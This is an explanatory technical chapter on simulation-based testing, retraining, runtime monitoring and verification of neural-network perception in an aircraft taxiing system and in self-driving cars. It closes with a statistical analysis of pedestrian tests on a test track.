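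The typical robustness value barely changed with starting position along the runway, except for runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. There it fell to about −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows another runway crossing this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated pictures the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings. If the aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second, as in the later studies, each run would cover 150 metres, which would explain why runs that started 100 metres before the crossing were affected.

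The researchers suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was causing TaxiNet's errors on clear afternoons. When they compared pictures from different times of day, they noticed that the shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. Bright light did not explain the errors, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day.

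To check, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied, and ran it twice. In the normal simulation, TaxiNet's performance fluctuated sharply through the afternoon. With shadows switched off in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because the light, the runway and the aircraft's position were the same in both experiments. The test relies on a simulator that can remove shadows without changing anything else, which nobody can do on a real runway.

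To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so they concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all the failures. Zhong and colleagues later used the same kind of substitution on openpilot's sensor software.

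Substituting true values for the network's estimates shows that a perfect network would have prevented the failures, but changing another part of the system might have prevented them too. A different controller, for example, might have stopped the aircraft when the estimated position jumped several metres between pictures. The Tempe crash is a similar case, since Uber could make its system safer by changing how it used the labels.

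### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network, keeping the size of the training set and the training settings the same so that only the choice of pictures changed.

For the *generic* network, the researchers drew new scenes from the runway program and took one picture from each. For the *Halton* network, they used evenly spaced values from the same ranges. Both networks did much better than the original, and the Halton network's performance no longer differed by time of day or cloud type. The crossing remained a problem, so for the *specialised* network they rewrote the program to take 50% of the pictures from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres and 35% from the first 400 metres, up from 20% each.

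They also tried *augmentation*, which means adding pictures to an existing training set. They added 20% more pictures and continued training the generic network. The extra pictures came from the ordinary runway program, from the area around the crossing, or from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
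| Generic | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | 86% | 0.5% |
| Generic + 20% ordinary pictures | 85% | not given |
| Generic + 20% learned failures | 82% | not given |
| Generic + 20% crossing pictures | 73% | not given |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the training set with a more varied one. With about 4,000 runs per network, chance could easily produce some of the smaller differences in the table, such as the gap between 82% and 83%. The drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large to be explained by chance in the runs, but it could still partly reflect luck in training, because the study gives results for only one network of each kind.

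The specialised network did better near the crossing, where the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Elsewhere on the runway, it did worse than the generic and Halton networks. Since the total number of pictures stayed the same, the share taken between 400 and 1,200 metres had fallen from 40% to 10%. The researchers suggest that a larger training set might avoid this trade-off.

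The augmentation results show that a network doesn't necessarily learn best from its own failures. Ordinary pictures raised the score by three points, failure pictures did not change it, and crossing pictures lowered it by nine, to 73%. Without the comparison, it would not have been clear that failure pictures helped less than the same number of ordinary ones. Fremont and colleagues found no form of augmentation that beat a larger training set generated from scratch. They don't explain the drop to 73%. Pictures of the crossing may contain too little information about the aircraft's position, because the markings are hidden, so training on them may teach the network unreliable cues.

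### Learning where the failures are

VerifAI learned its distribution of failures by *cross-entropy sampling*, an active method that gradually moves the tests towards conditions in which the system fails. The general method has five steps:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into intervals, and give every interval the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of tests with these probabilities and simulate them.
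3. Keep the tests with low robustness values, for instance all those below zero.
4. Work out what share of the kept tests falls into each interval, and move the probabilities part of the way towards those shares.
5. Draw the next batch with the new probabilities, and repeat until they settle.

Suppose a 2,000-metre runway is divided into ten 200-metre intervals, and each test has a 10% chance of falling in any given interval. In a batch of 200 tests, 40 fail, and half of those failures are in one interval. Moving that interval's probability halfway from 10% to 50% gives 30%, so the next batch of 200 will have about 60 tests there instead of 20.

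The researchers applied the method to the generic network for about 1,200 runs. The learned distribution gave about 79% probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% to the first 200 metres. All other distances together had about 1%. VerifAI thus found on its own the weak spots that the researchers had seen in their plots.

However, these percentages overstate how concentrated the failures were. The generic network failed in 18% of all runs, and only 10% of the ordinary starting points lie between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. Even if every run from there had failed, those runs would make up only 10/18, or 56%, of the failures.

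The repeated updates can produce this exaggeration. If interval *i* has probability pᵢ and its tests fail at a rate fᵢ, its share of the failures is pᵢfᵢ divided by the sum of that product over all intervals. If the probabilities start out equal and each update replaces them with these shares, pᵢ is proportional to fᵢᵏ after *k* rounds. After five rounds, an interval where every test fails is 32 times as likely as one where half of them fail. Some versions of the method correct for this by giving less weight to failures from intervals that the search already samples more often. Without the correction, the method finds the worst conditions well but represents the distribution of failures poorly, and a training set drawn from it will contain few examples of the less common failures. That may be one reason the learned failures did not improve the network.

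### A failure rate of 14%

Even the best network failed in 14% of runs. Fremont and colleagues say that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and add that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

The figure is also not an estimate of how often a real aircraft would fail. It is probably too pessimistic in one way, because an aircraft taxiing normally is rarely 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it. But it is too optimistic about performance in new conditions. The generic and Halton networks were trained on scenes from the same program used to test them, and the specialised network was trained on scenes from a reweighted version of it. All the scenes used one runway and one simulator, so the tests don't show how any of the networks would perform at another airport or with a real camera.

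The estimated rate of runway departures is worrying even if it is several times higher than the true rate. If every half minute of taxiing carried an independent 0.5% risk, an aircraft would leave the runway in about one in 20 five-minute taxis.

Boeing has since tried automated taxiing on real aircraft. Boeing (2025) describes a demonstration at a NASA site in California in which a single-engine Cessna taxied back and forth on a runway under digital commands from a nearby trailer. The pilots on board largely kept their hands off the controls. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing ran trials of machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out what regulators should require. TaxiNet's failure rates shouldn't be applied to these trials.

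### Handing over to a safer controller

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and use the test results to avoid relying on it in conditions where it tends to fail. This requires a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the system while it operates and raises an alert when a failure is likely. In the *Simplex architecture*, a common design for this purpose, the alert switches control from a capable but unproven controller to a simpler one that engineers trust. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) demonstrated such a safeguard for a taxiing network.

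Knowing when to switch is difficult. The monitor has to recognise when the aircraft leaves the network's operational design domain, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify that domain. Although Boeing could easily write down the 1.5-metre rule, it could not have listed clear afternoons as a danger before the tests.

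Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used VerifAI to learn such conditions from simulations of TaxiNet. They ran 500 simulations with a looser limit of 2.5 metres and cut each run into short segments. To give enough warning, they labelled a segment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the ten time steps that followed a five-step gap after the segment. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label. The training penalised missed dangers more heavily than false alarms, so the tree raised more unnecessary alerts but missed fewer of the situations in which the aircraft left the runway.

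The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It did not use the camera pictures or the network's estimates, because these could be wrong in the situations the monitor had to detect. Most of its alerts came between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, consistent with the shadow experiment.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markings 1,000 feet from the start of the runway, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers trained a second monitor that also received information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. When the aircraft had been driving over them for that long, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor returned control to TaxiNet after the marks ended.

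Fremont and colleagues had dropped their tyre mark from the tests because it made almost no difference. A single mark may well be harmless while a long stretch of them is dangerous, so a tester who chooses too narrow a range for a parameter can miss a cause of failure.

The evidence that the monitors help consists of example runs, without failure rates for the system with and without them. The safe controller was a simple program standing in for a human pilot, so the runs don't account for a pilot who is slow to react. The first monitor would hand over control on most sunny afternoons, which is safe but makes the automation much less useful. A monitor also fits only the network it was trained for. If the network were retrained to remove the shadow problem, the old monitor would keep raising alerts about shadows and might miss new weaknesses, such as the specialised network's poorer performance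 along much of the runway.

### Monitoring the camera pictures

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a monitor that takes the camera pictures as input. They labelled a picture as dangerous if the aircraft would later leave the runway, regardless of the size of the network's error on that picture. An error of 2 metres may be harmless in the middle of a wide runway but serious near its edge.

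To find the dangerous positions, they built on *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022). For each starting position and heading *x*, the method computes

V(x) = the smallest value of l during the next 8 seconds

where l is the distance to the edge of the runway, counted as negative once the aircraft is past it. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway. V is in effect the robustness value of "always stay on the runway", computed for every starting point instead of for one run at a time. The researchers used a grid of about a million combinations of offset, distance and heading. At each one, X-Plane drew the picture and TaxiNet produced its steering command, and the program worked backwards from the runway's edge to find every state that leads there.

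They repeated this for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud. They used the results to label 240,000 pictures automatically, and trained an image classifier on those pictures to serve as the monitor. They tested it at a new time of day on the three runways from training, and at two new airports. It flagged 90% to 97% of the dangerous pictures, and did worst at San Francisco, one of the new airports. An aircraft takes many pictures as it drifts towards the edge, so the monitor has several chances to catch a failure, but successive pictures look alike, so it may well miss several in a row.

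The monitor learned some distinctions that nobody had programmed. It flagged daytime pictures taken near the edge of the runway but accepted similar ones at night, because the runway lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position there. Gupta and colleagues report that their monitor did better than monitors that check for large errors in the network's estimates or for disagreement between several networks.

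Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grids with a neural network that takes the time of day and cloud cover as inputs, which removed the need for a separate calculation for each condition. They also added a statistical guarantee on the share of failures that the monitor catches. This guarantee comes from conformal prediction and holds only if the conditions in use resemble those in the data used to set the alarm threshold. They then retrained TaxiNet on the failures, but warn that retraining can create new ones, so the search has to be repeated after each change.

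Monitors can also choose between several networks. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, trained 15 driving networks on different conditions in a car simulator. Their monitor uses the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distance to other road users to estimate each network's probability of breaking the safety rules. It picks the network with the lowest probability, or a slow, cautious controller if none seems safe enough.

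This worked better than averaging the 15 networks' outputs, an approach that broke the rules in more than half of the runs in a steering task and almost 90% in a harder task with pedestrians and traffic. But even when the researchers let the monitor switch to the cautious controller unnecessarily up to 30% of the time, about 20% of the steering runs and 30% of the harder ones still broke the rules. When they instead trained every steering network on the full range of conditions, averaging did slightly better than the monitor did without its cautious controller. Such a monitor is most useful when the networks have different weaknesses and the conditions can be distinguished from its inputs. The monitor in this study had trouble, for example, choosing between a network trained on heavy rain at noon and one trained on heavy rain at sunset.

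Most monitoring research still focuses on the model itself. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that do use information about the surrounding system, and argues that an alert based only on unusual inputs can't show whether a change is harmful.

### Testing compared with proof

Formal verification tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every input in a given set, instead of searching for inputs that violate it. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied this method to two other Boeing networks in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*.

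One of the two networks recognises people and vehicles in colour pictures and has about 100,000 artificial neurons. For each of 20 pictures, the researchers checked whether any change to the pixels within a limit ε could alter the network's answer. With ε = 0.0001, their program proved all 20 answers stable, taking about 40 minutes each on average. With ε = 0.001, it proved six stable, found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on 12, with a limit of two hours per picture. With ε = 0.01, it proved none stable, found counterexamples for ten and ran out of time on the other ten. The other network, which predicts collisions during landing, has only eight inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, and the program answered every question about it in under a second.

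These proofs are stronger than any number of passed tests, but they cover only tiny changes to individual pictures, whereas a shadow alters many pixels by a large amount. They also cover only the network itself, not how an aircraft responds to the network's outputs.

Other researchers have tried to verify a taxiing aircraft in closed loop, which requires a mathematical description of what the camera will see from each position. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) simplifies the problem by dividing the aircraft's positions into discrete states and treating TaxiNet as a classifier that picks one. The 2021 study with the steering rule replaces the camera with a generative model, a neural network that produces a runway picture for any offset and heading. The generative model and the steering network are joined into a single network that a verification program can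 analyse.

According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), earlier work on this approach had to shrink colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, which reduces 216,000 numbers to 128. It also had to replace the original picture generator with a smaller one. Any proof then applies to the pictures the smaller generator can produce, so it covers shadows, skid marks and runway crossings only as far as that generator reproduces them.

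## Retraining an object detector on its own errors

Adding failure pictures to TaxiNet's training set helped less than adding the same number of ordinary pictures. An earlier experiment had made retraining on errors look much more effective. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. They then searched for pictures the detector got wrong and trained it again with those pictures added. The researchers call these pictures counterexamples, but they show only component errors, because the detector in the experiment isn't connected to a system that drives or brakes.

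### The retraining loop

The detector was squeezeDet, a network designed to find cars in real time. An image generator pasted cars, chosen from 36 models, onto 35 road photographs. Fourteen semantic parameters set the background, the models and positions of up to three cars, and the image's brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. The generator placed the cars, so nobody had to draw the correct bounding boxes by hand.

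A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. *Precision* is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of cars that the detector finds. If it finds two of three cars and draws one box around empty road, both are 67%. Dreossi and colleagues counted a picture as an error if either figure was below 75%. Their loop has five steps:

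1. Choose values for the 14 parameters and generate the picture.
2. Run the detector and compare its boxes with the true ones.
3. If the picture is an error, save it and record its parameters in an *error table*.
4. When there are enough errors, add half of them to the training set and keep the other half for testing.
5. Retrain the detector, and repeat the search on the new version.

The first detector trained on 1,500 pictures and scored over 98% for both precision and recall on 750 others. The researchers then collected 1,500 of its errors with each of four sampling methods: random, Halton, cross-entropy, and random with a minimum difference between pictures. For comparison, they also tried ordinary augmentation, in which they cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original training pictures. These are the average scores on five test sets, all made up of the first detector's errors:

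| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 64.9% | 76.2% |
| 750 errors, random | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| 750 errors, Halton | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| 750 errors, cross-entropy | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| 750 errors, random with minimum difference | 75.0% | 86.0% |

Retraining on errors clearly beat ordinary augmentation, but the comparison was biased in its favor. The test sets contain only pictures that the first detector got wrong, so almost any change to the network would raise the score. Ordinary augmentation also reuses old pictures, whereas the errors are pictures of new combinations of cars and roads. A fairer comparison would add 750 new pictures without checking whether the detector got them wrong, as in the TaxiNet study.

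Dreossi and colleagues ran the loop three times with random sampling, adding errors equal to 8% to 50% of the original training set. After the first round, the best detector's precision on held-out errors had risen from 70% to 82%. A new search then found pictures on which this detector's precision was 59%. The best detector of the second round reached 82% on those pictures, but 53% on a new set of its own errors. A held-out set of old errors can therefore be used to check whether retraining fixed them, but not how many other errors remain.

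Search time gives some idea of how many errors remain. The three rounds took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing effort as an informal measure of assurance, which is reasonable if each round looked for a similar number of errors. Accuracy on the original test set rose slightly, but old errors could return. One second-round detector scored only 73% on the held-out half of the first round's errors, although the other half was still in its training set.

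These results all come from pictures made by one generator. A detector can learn to recognise the generator's pasted cars without getting better at recognising cars in photographs, and a test set from the same generator won't reveal this. Dreossi and colleagues deliberately used only synthetic pictures to keep the comparison clean, and left real ones to later work.

### Reading an error table

Suppose a detector gets 10 of 200 generated pictures wrong, and the error table looks like this:

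| Error | Background | Car colour | View | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forest | white | rear | 35 |
| 2 | forest | white | rear | 20 |
| 3 | tunnel | red | rear | 40 |
| 4 | forest | white | front | 28 |
| 5 | forest | white | rear | 48 |
| 6 | city | blue | rear | 12 |
| 7 | forest | white | rear | 15 |
| 8 | forest | white | front | 44 |
| 9 | desert | black | rear | 31 |
| 10 | forest | white | rear | 23 |

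The rear view is the most common feature, appearing in eight of the ten errors. But if 160 of the 200 pictures show the car from behind, the error rate for rear views is 8 in 160, or 5%, the same as for all pictures. White cars in a forest account for only seven errors, but if 20 pictures show that combination, its error rate is 35%, compared with 1.7% for the other 180.

The tester now generates 100 new pictures of white cars in forests, varying the view, distance and brightness. If the error rate stays the same, the detector will get about 35 wrong, compared with five from the ordinary generator. The tester puts half of them in the training set and half in the test set. The tester also uses the new pictures to check whether the pattern is real, because comparing enough combinations will turn up one that looks dangerous by chance.

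In their own analysis, Dreossi and colleagues didn't compare the errors with the full set of pictures. Among 500 errors, they found 13 with a forest road, a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera, and concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. Without knowing how often the generator produced that scene, a reader can't tell whether 13 is a lot. For numerical parameters, they looked for the direction in which the errors varied most. The paper interprets the result in contradictory ways: a parameter that varies widely among the errors could be one the detector is sensitive to, or one that makes no difference.

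The table still made the search more efficient. When sampling was limited to the car models, backgrounds and parameters highlighted in the table, 10,000 attempts produced 329 errors, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures from this limited sampling gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed test set, almost the same as retraining on 750 random errors. The toolkit described in *VERIFAI* (2019) can also pick retraining pictures from the table at random or choose the most similar ones.

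### Rules for when a detector fails

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, avoided the missing-comparison problem by recording successes as well as errors. They wrote four traffic scenes in Scenic, used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to draw 950 pictures of each, and ran squeezeDet on them. Two standard methods then extracted rules that separate the errors from the successes. One was a decision tree. The other, called *anchors*, looks for a short list of conditions under which a particular result almost always recurs. To test a rule for failure, the researchers added it to the Scenic program and generated 500 new pictures:

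| Scene | Errors before | Errors under the rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sticking out from a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | one car model, within 8.84 m, left of a certain point |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | after 7:30, any weather but "neutral", nearer car within 11.3 m |
| Three cars merging, with the sun rising ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | before 8:00, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's direction and another's colour |
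| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | three car models and three colour ranges |

Because the pictures were new, the higher error rates are good evidence that the rules describe real weaknesses. Some of the rules also suggest a cause. For example, the early hour in the rule for the third scene could be explained by glare from the rising sun. The rule for the fourth scene is harder to interpret, because it includes conditions such as a green value between 92.25 and 158 on one car.

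Kim and colleagues report that the rules for failure also missed most of the errors, and in some cases all of them, so a picture that matches none of them isn't necessarily safe. The rules for success are more useful for judging whether a picture is safe. In the traffic-island scene, the detector was right 65.3% of the time overall, but 89.4% when the car was more than about 11 metres away. A designer could use such a limit to decide when to rely on the detector, much as TaxiNet's monitor used the weather and time of day. Kim and colleagues did not retrain the detector.

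### Training on a hard kind of scene

A tester can also generate a class of difficult scenes instead of searching for individual errors. The paper that introduced the language, *Scenic* (2018), tried this with squeezeDet and the same video game. The researchers replaced 250 of 5,000 training pictures with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on other scenes of this kind rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and recall from 65.7% to 67.3%. Performance on ordinary pictures did not change.

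In another experiment, they started from a single picture in which the detector had mistaken one car for three. They varied one or two features at a time and generated 150 pictures for each variation. Precision was 80% when they changed the car's model and colour, but only 51% when they changed the background, so the background probably did not cause the error. Further variations suggested that the cause was the car's closeness to the camera, which agrees with the short distances in Kim and colleagues' rules.

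The researchers then replaced 400 of the detector's 4,000 training pictures. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the picture it had got wrong lowered precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 78.7%. Using new pictures of varied cars close to the camera instead raised precision to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When the researchers also required a shallow viewing angle, precision was only 84.0%. Copies of one error seem to teach the network that one picture, so it is better to work out what made the picture hard and vary everything else.

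### Weighting errors by their consequences

None of these methods distinguishes a harmless missed car from a dangerous one. Training normally minimises the average loss over all pictures. To account for consequences, a developer can give each picture a weight:

L = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₘℓₘ) / m

Here ℓᵢ is the usual loss on picture i, and wᵢ reflects how much an error on that picture would harm the system. One way to choose wᵢ is to simulate the system once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, and use the drop in the robustness value as the weight. In the emergency-brake study, the run from 27 mph and 45 metres scored 9.09 when AlexNet detected the car and −23.86 when it missed it, so that picture would get a weight of about 33. A picture of a car within radar range would get a weight of zero, because the brake does not use the classifier at that range.

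A developer would have to recalculate these weights after any change to the brake or the requirement. The weights also apply to each picture separately, although a crash usually takes a series of errors.

The loss function that Seshia and colleagues tried on their cow detector weights errors by confidence instead. For a picture with two possible labels, it is

max(0, k + p_wrong − p_right)

where p_wrong and p_right are the network's probabilities for the two labels, and a negative k sets the tolerance for unconfident mistakes.

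A network that always gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of zero for any k of zero or below. Training can therefore reach zero loss without teaching the network anything, which would explain why the cow networks ended up close to chance. Their accuracy on the earlier errors also varied erratically with k, from 0% at k = −0.01 to 89% at −0.1 and 77% at −0.25. The experiment gives no reason to expect this loss to prevent collisions, and it did not test weights based on consequences.

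### From better detection to safer driving

Finding more cars in pictures does not necessarily make a vehicle safer. In the cow experiment, the retrained car still hit the cow. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained networks that plan a car's path directly from camera pictures, then let them drive in simulation. They rebuilt recorded street scenes in 3D and added a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision.

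Their *failure map* is a table of the failure rates for four ranges of warning time. Each range's share of the next round's training scenes is proportional to its failure rate. If the rates are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The final tests used 20 street scenes that had not been used for training or for choosing between versions of a model.

Luo and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the 2018 study, between training on new scenes that target past failures and the same amount of training on new scenes that ignore them. A model called ReCogDrive initially planned a collision-free path in 39% of test scenes. This rose to 75% with the failure map, and to about 69% when the new scenes ignored past failures. Most of the gain therefore came from training on this kind of scene, and about six points came from concentrating on failures.

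The researchers paired every scene with a copy that left out the pedestrian. When they excluded these pairs from training, the collision-free share rose to 94%, but only because the model braked everywhere. Its progress along the empty road fell from 67% of the expected distance to 22%.

Those scores come from *open-loop* tests, in which the model plans from prepared pictures and the car does not follow its plans. In closed loop, where the car does follow them, the results could reverse. Open-loop retraining raised the collision-free share for another model, AutoVLA, from 26% to 58%, but when AutoVLA drove, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before the retraining. Two further rounds of retraining in closed loop cut this to 12%.

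In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) retrained two driving models on 100 generated near-collisions, without selecting each model's own errors. To check for overfitting to the generator, they tested the models in a simulator with different image-rendering software. SparseDrive crashed in 28.2% of 2,000 runs, down from 52.7%, so its improvement was not limited to the original generator. UniAD's crash rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, although its planned paths on new scenes from the original generator had become far more accurate.

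SparseDrive's plans were also further from the human driver's path on ordinary roads, 1.62 metres away after three seconds instead of 0.95. The researchers kept the version that did best in closed loop. If they chose it with the same simulator tests, the 28.2% is somewhat optimistic, and a separate set of test scenes would give a fairer figure.

Luo and colleagues also tested three versions of ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original passed safely in one of five runs, and the version retrained in open loop did so in four of five. The version retrained further in closed loop had been the safest in simulation, but it passed safely in only two of five. Five runs each are too few to rank the two retrained versions, but the track results don't confirm the order found in simulation.

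## Simulated pedestrian tests repeated on a track

A simulator lets testers run thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but the results are useful only if the real car behaves roughly the same way. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulation and track more directly than Luo and colleagues did. They searched for failures in a simulated copy of a test track, then chose seven of the simulated tests and repeated them on the real track with a real car. The team came from the American Automobile Association, the Californian group that tested TaxiNet, and LG Electronics, whose simulator they used.

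### A pedestrian who hesitates

The track belongs to GoMentum Station, a test site for automated vehicles in Concord, California. The researchers drove around it with a lidar and cameras. They turned the scans into a three-dimensional model of the road surface, kerbs, signs and buildings, and covered the model with textures from tens of thousands of photographs.

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects obstacles with neural networks that process lidar data, predicts where the obstacles will go, and plans a path. LG's simulator, LGSVL, fed sensor data to the same program, so the tests covered the whole driving system in closed loop.

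In every test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road in front of it, stops part of the way across and then walks on. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second. A Scenic program varies three parameters:

- the delay between the moment the car starts and the moment the pedestrian starts, from 7 to 15 seconds;
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping, from about 4 to 7 metres;
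- the length of the hesitation.

The specification requires the car never to come close to the pedestrian:

G (dist > 2.5)

Here dist is the distance in metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The researchers used the centres because their link to the simulator did not yet measure the gap between the two surfaces. The limit has to be large because the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. But the car's side is only 0.95 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian at the limit is about 40 centimetres from the bumper when straight ahead and more than 1.5 metres from the door when beside the car. A run can therefore violate the specification without coming close to a collision.

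### Choosing seven tests out of 1,294

VerifAI drew 1,294 tests from the Scenic program and simulated them. About 26 of them (2%) violated the specification. The team could not have repeated all 1,294 tests on the track. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and calibrate the equipment, and another half-day to complete about 25 runs. At that rate, 1,294 runs would take about 52 half-days.

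The researchers plotted the robustness value of each test against its parameters and picked three kinds of test. The *failing* cases, F1 and F2, violated the specification in simulation. The *marginal* cases, M1 to M3, satisfied it but lay close to failing tests in the plot, so a small timing error on the track might turn them into failures. The *safe* cases, S1 and S2, satisfied it and were surrounded by safe tests. Most failures formed one cluster of tests with short walks and short delays. Others occurred at long delays, but the researchers left these out of the track tests because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

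The equipment also influenced the choice of parameters. On the track, a motor pulled a platform with a pedestrian dummy across the road. The researchers first wanted the platform to start when the car reached a certain distance, but the platform could not do this automatically, and a person judging the distance by eye was not accurate enough. They instead set the platform to start a certain time after the car began to move, and someone with a countdown timer triggered it by hand.

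### What happened on the track

The team completed 23 runs of the seven cases. The table gives the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian in each run:

| Case | Start delay (s) | Walk (m) | Hesitation (s) | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
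| F2 | 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 8.50 | 4.23 | 2.13 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 8.77 | 5.02 | 1.96 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 8.39 | 6.33 | 2.50 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of the failing cases violated the specification, and one of them, the first run of F1, ended in a collision. In that run, the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, until it hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe.

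The exception was the first run of M3, which the researchers describe as a very near miss. The car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Only S2 had kept a larger distance in simulation; even the "safe" case S1 had come closer than M3. The researchers had classed M3 as marginal because of its neighbours in the plot. A tester who looked only at M3's own robustness value would have had no reason to worry, so it seems sensible to check the neighbouring tests too, although this is only one run.

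The distances are also a poor guide to how serious a run was. The smallest distance in the only collision was 2.06 metres, while a run of F2 reached 1.58 metres without a collision. The researchers' estimate of the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the car's speed relative to the pedestrian, has the same problem. Its lowest value was 2.10 seconds in the collision run but 0.75 seconds in the M3 near miss, probably because the car was creeping when it hit the dummy. A specification based on the gap between the two surfaces would avoid this problem.

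In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated one had, so the simulator was usually too pessimistic. However, it did not predict the near miss in M3, and even S1 had a run that cleared the limit by only 29 centimetres.

### How much 23 runs can show

Five unsafe runs out of eight is 62.5%, and 14 safe runs out of 15 is 93.3%. Both percentages come from so few runs that the true rates could be quite different. A *confidence interval* gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. If every run has the same probability p of being unsafe, and the runs don't affect one another, the probability of exactly k unsafe runs in n is

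C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the binomial distribution. To find the lower end of an exact 95% interval for five out of eight, look for the p at which five or more unsafe runs would happen only 2.5% of the time. That is about 24%. The upper end is the p at which five or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 91%. For 14 safe runs out of 15, the same calculation gives a range from 68% to 99.8%.

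A 95% interval means that if many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The data for the failing cases are consistent with a simulator whose predicted failures come true anywhere from a quarter of the time to nine times out of ten. All five runs of the two safe cases were safe, which gives an interval of 48% to 100% for those cases.

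Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent tests of the simulator. All eight failing runs came from two cases, with the same car, junction and equipment. Fremont and colleagues report percentages of "test cases", but these are percentages of runs. Both failing cases and one of the five others had at least one unsafe run.

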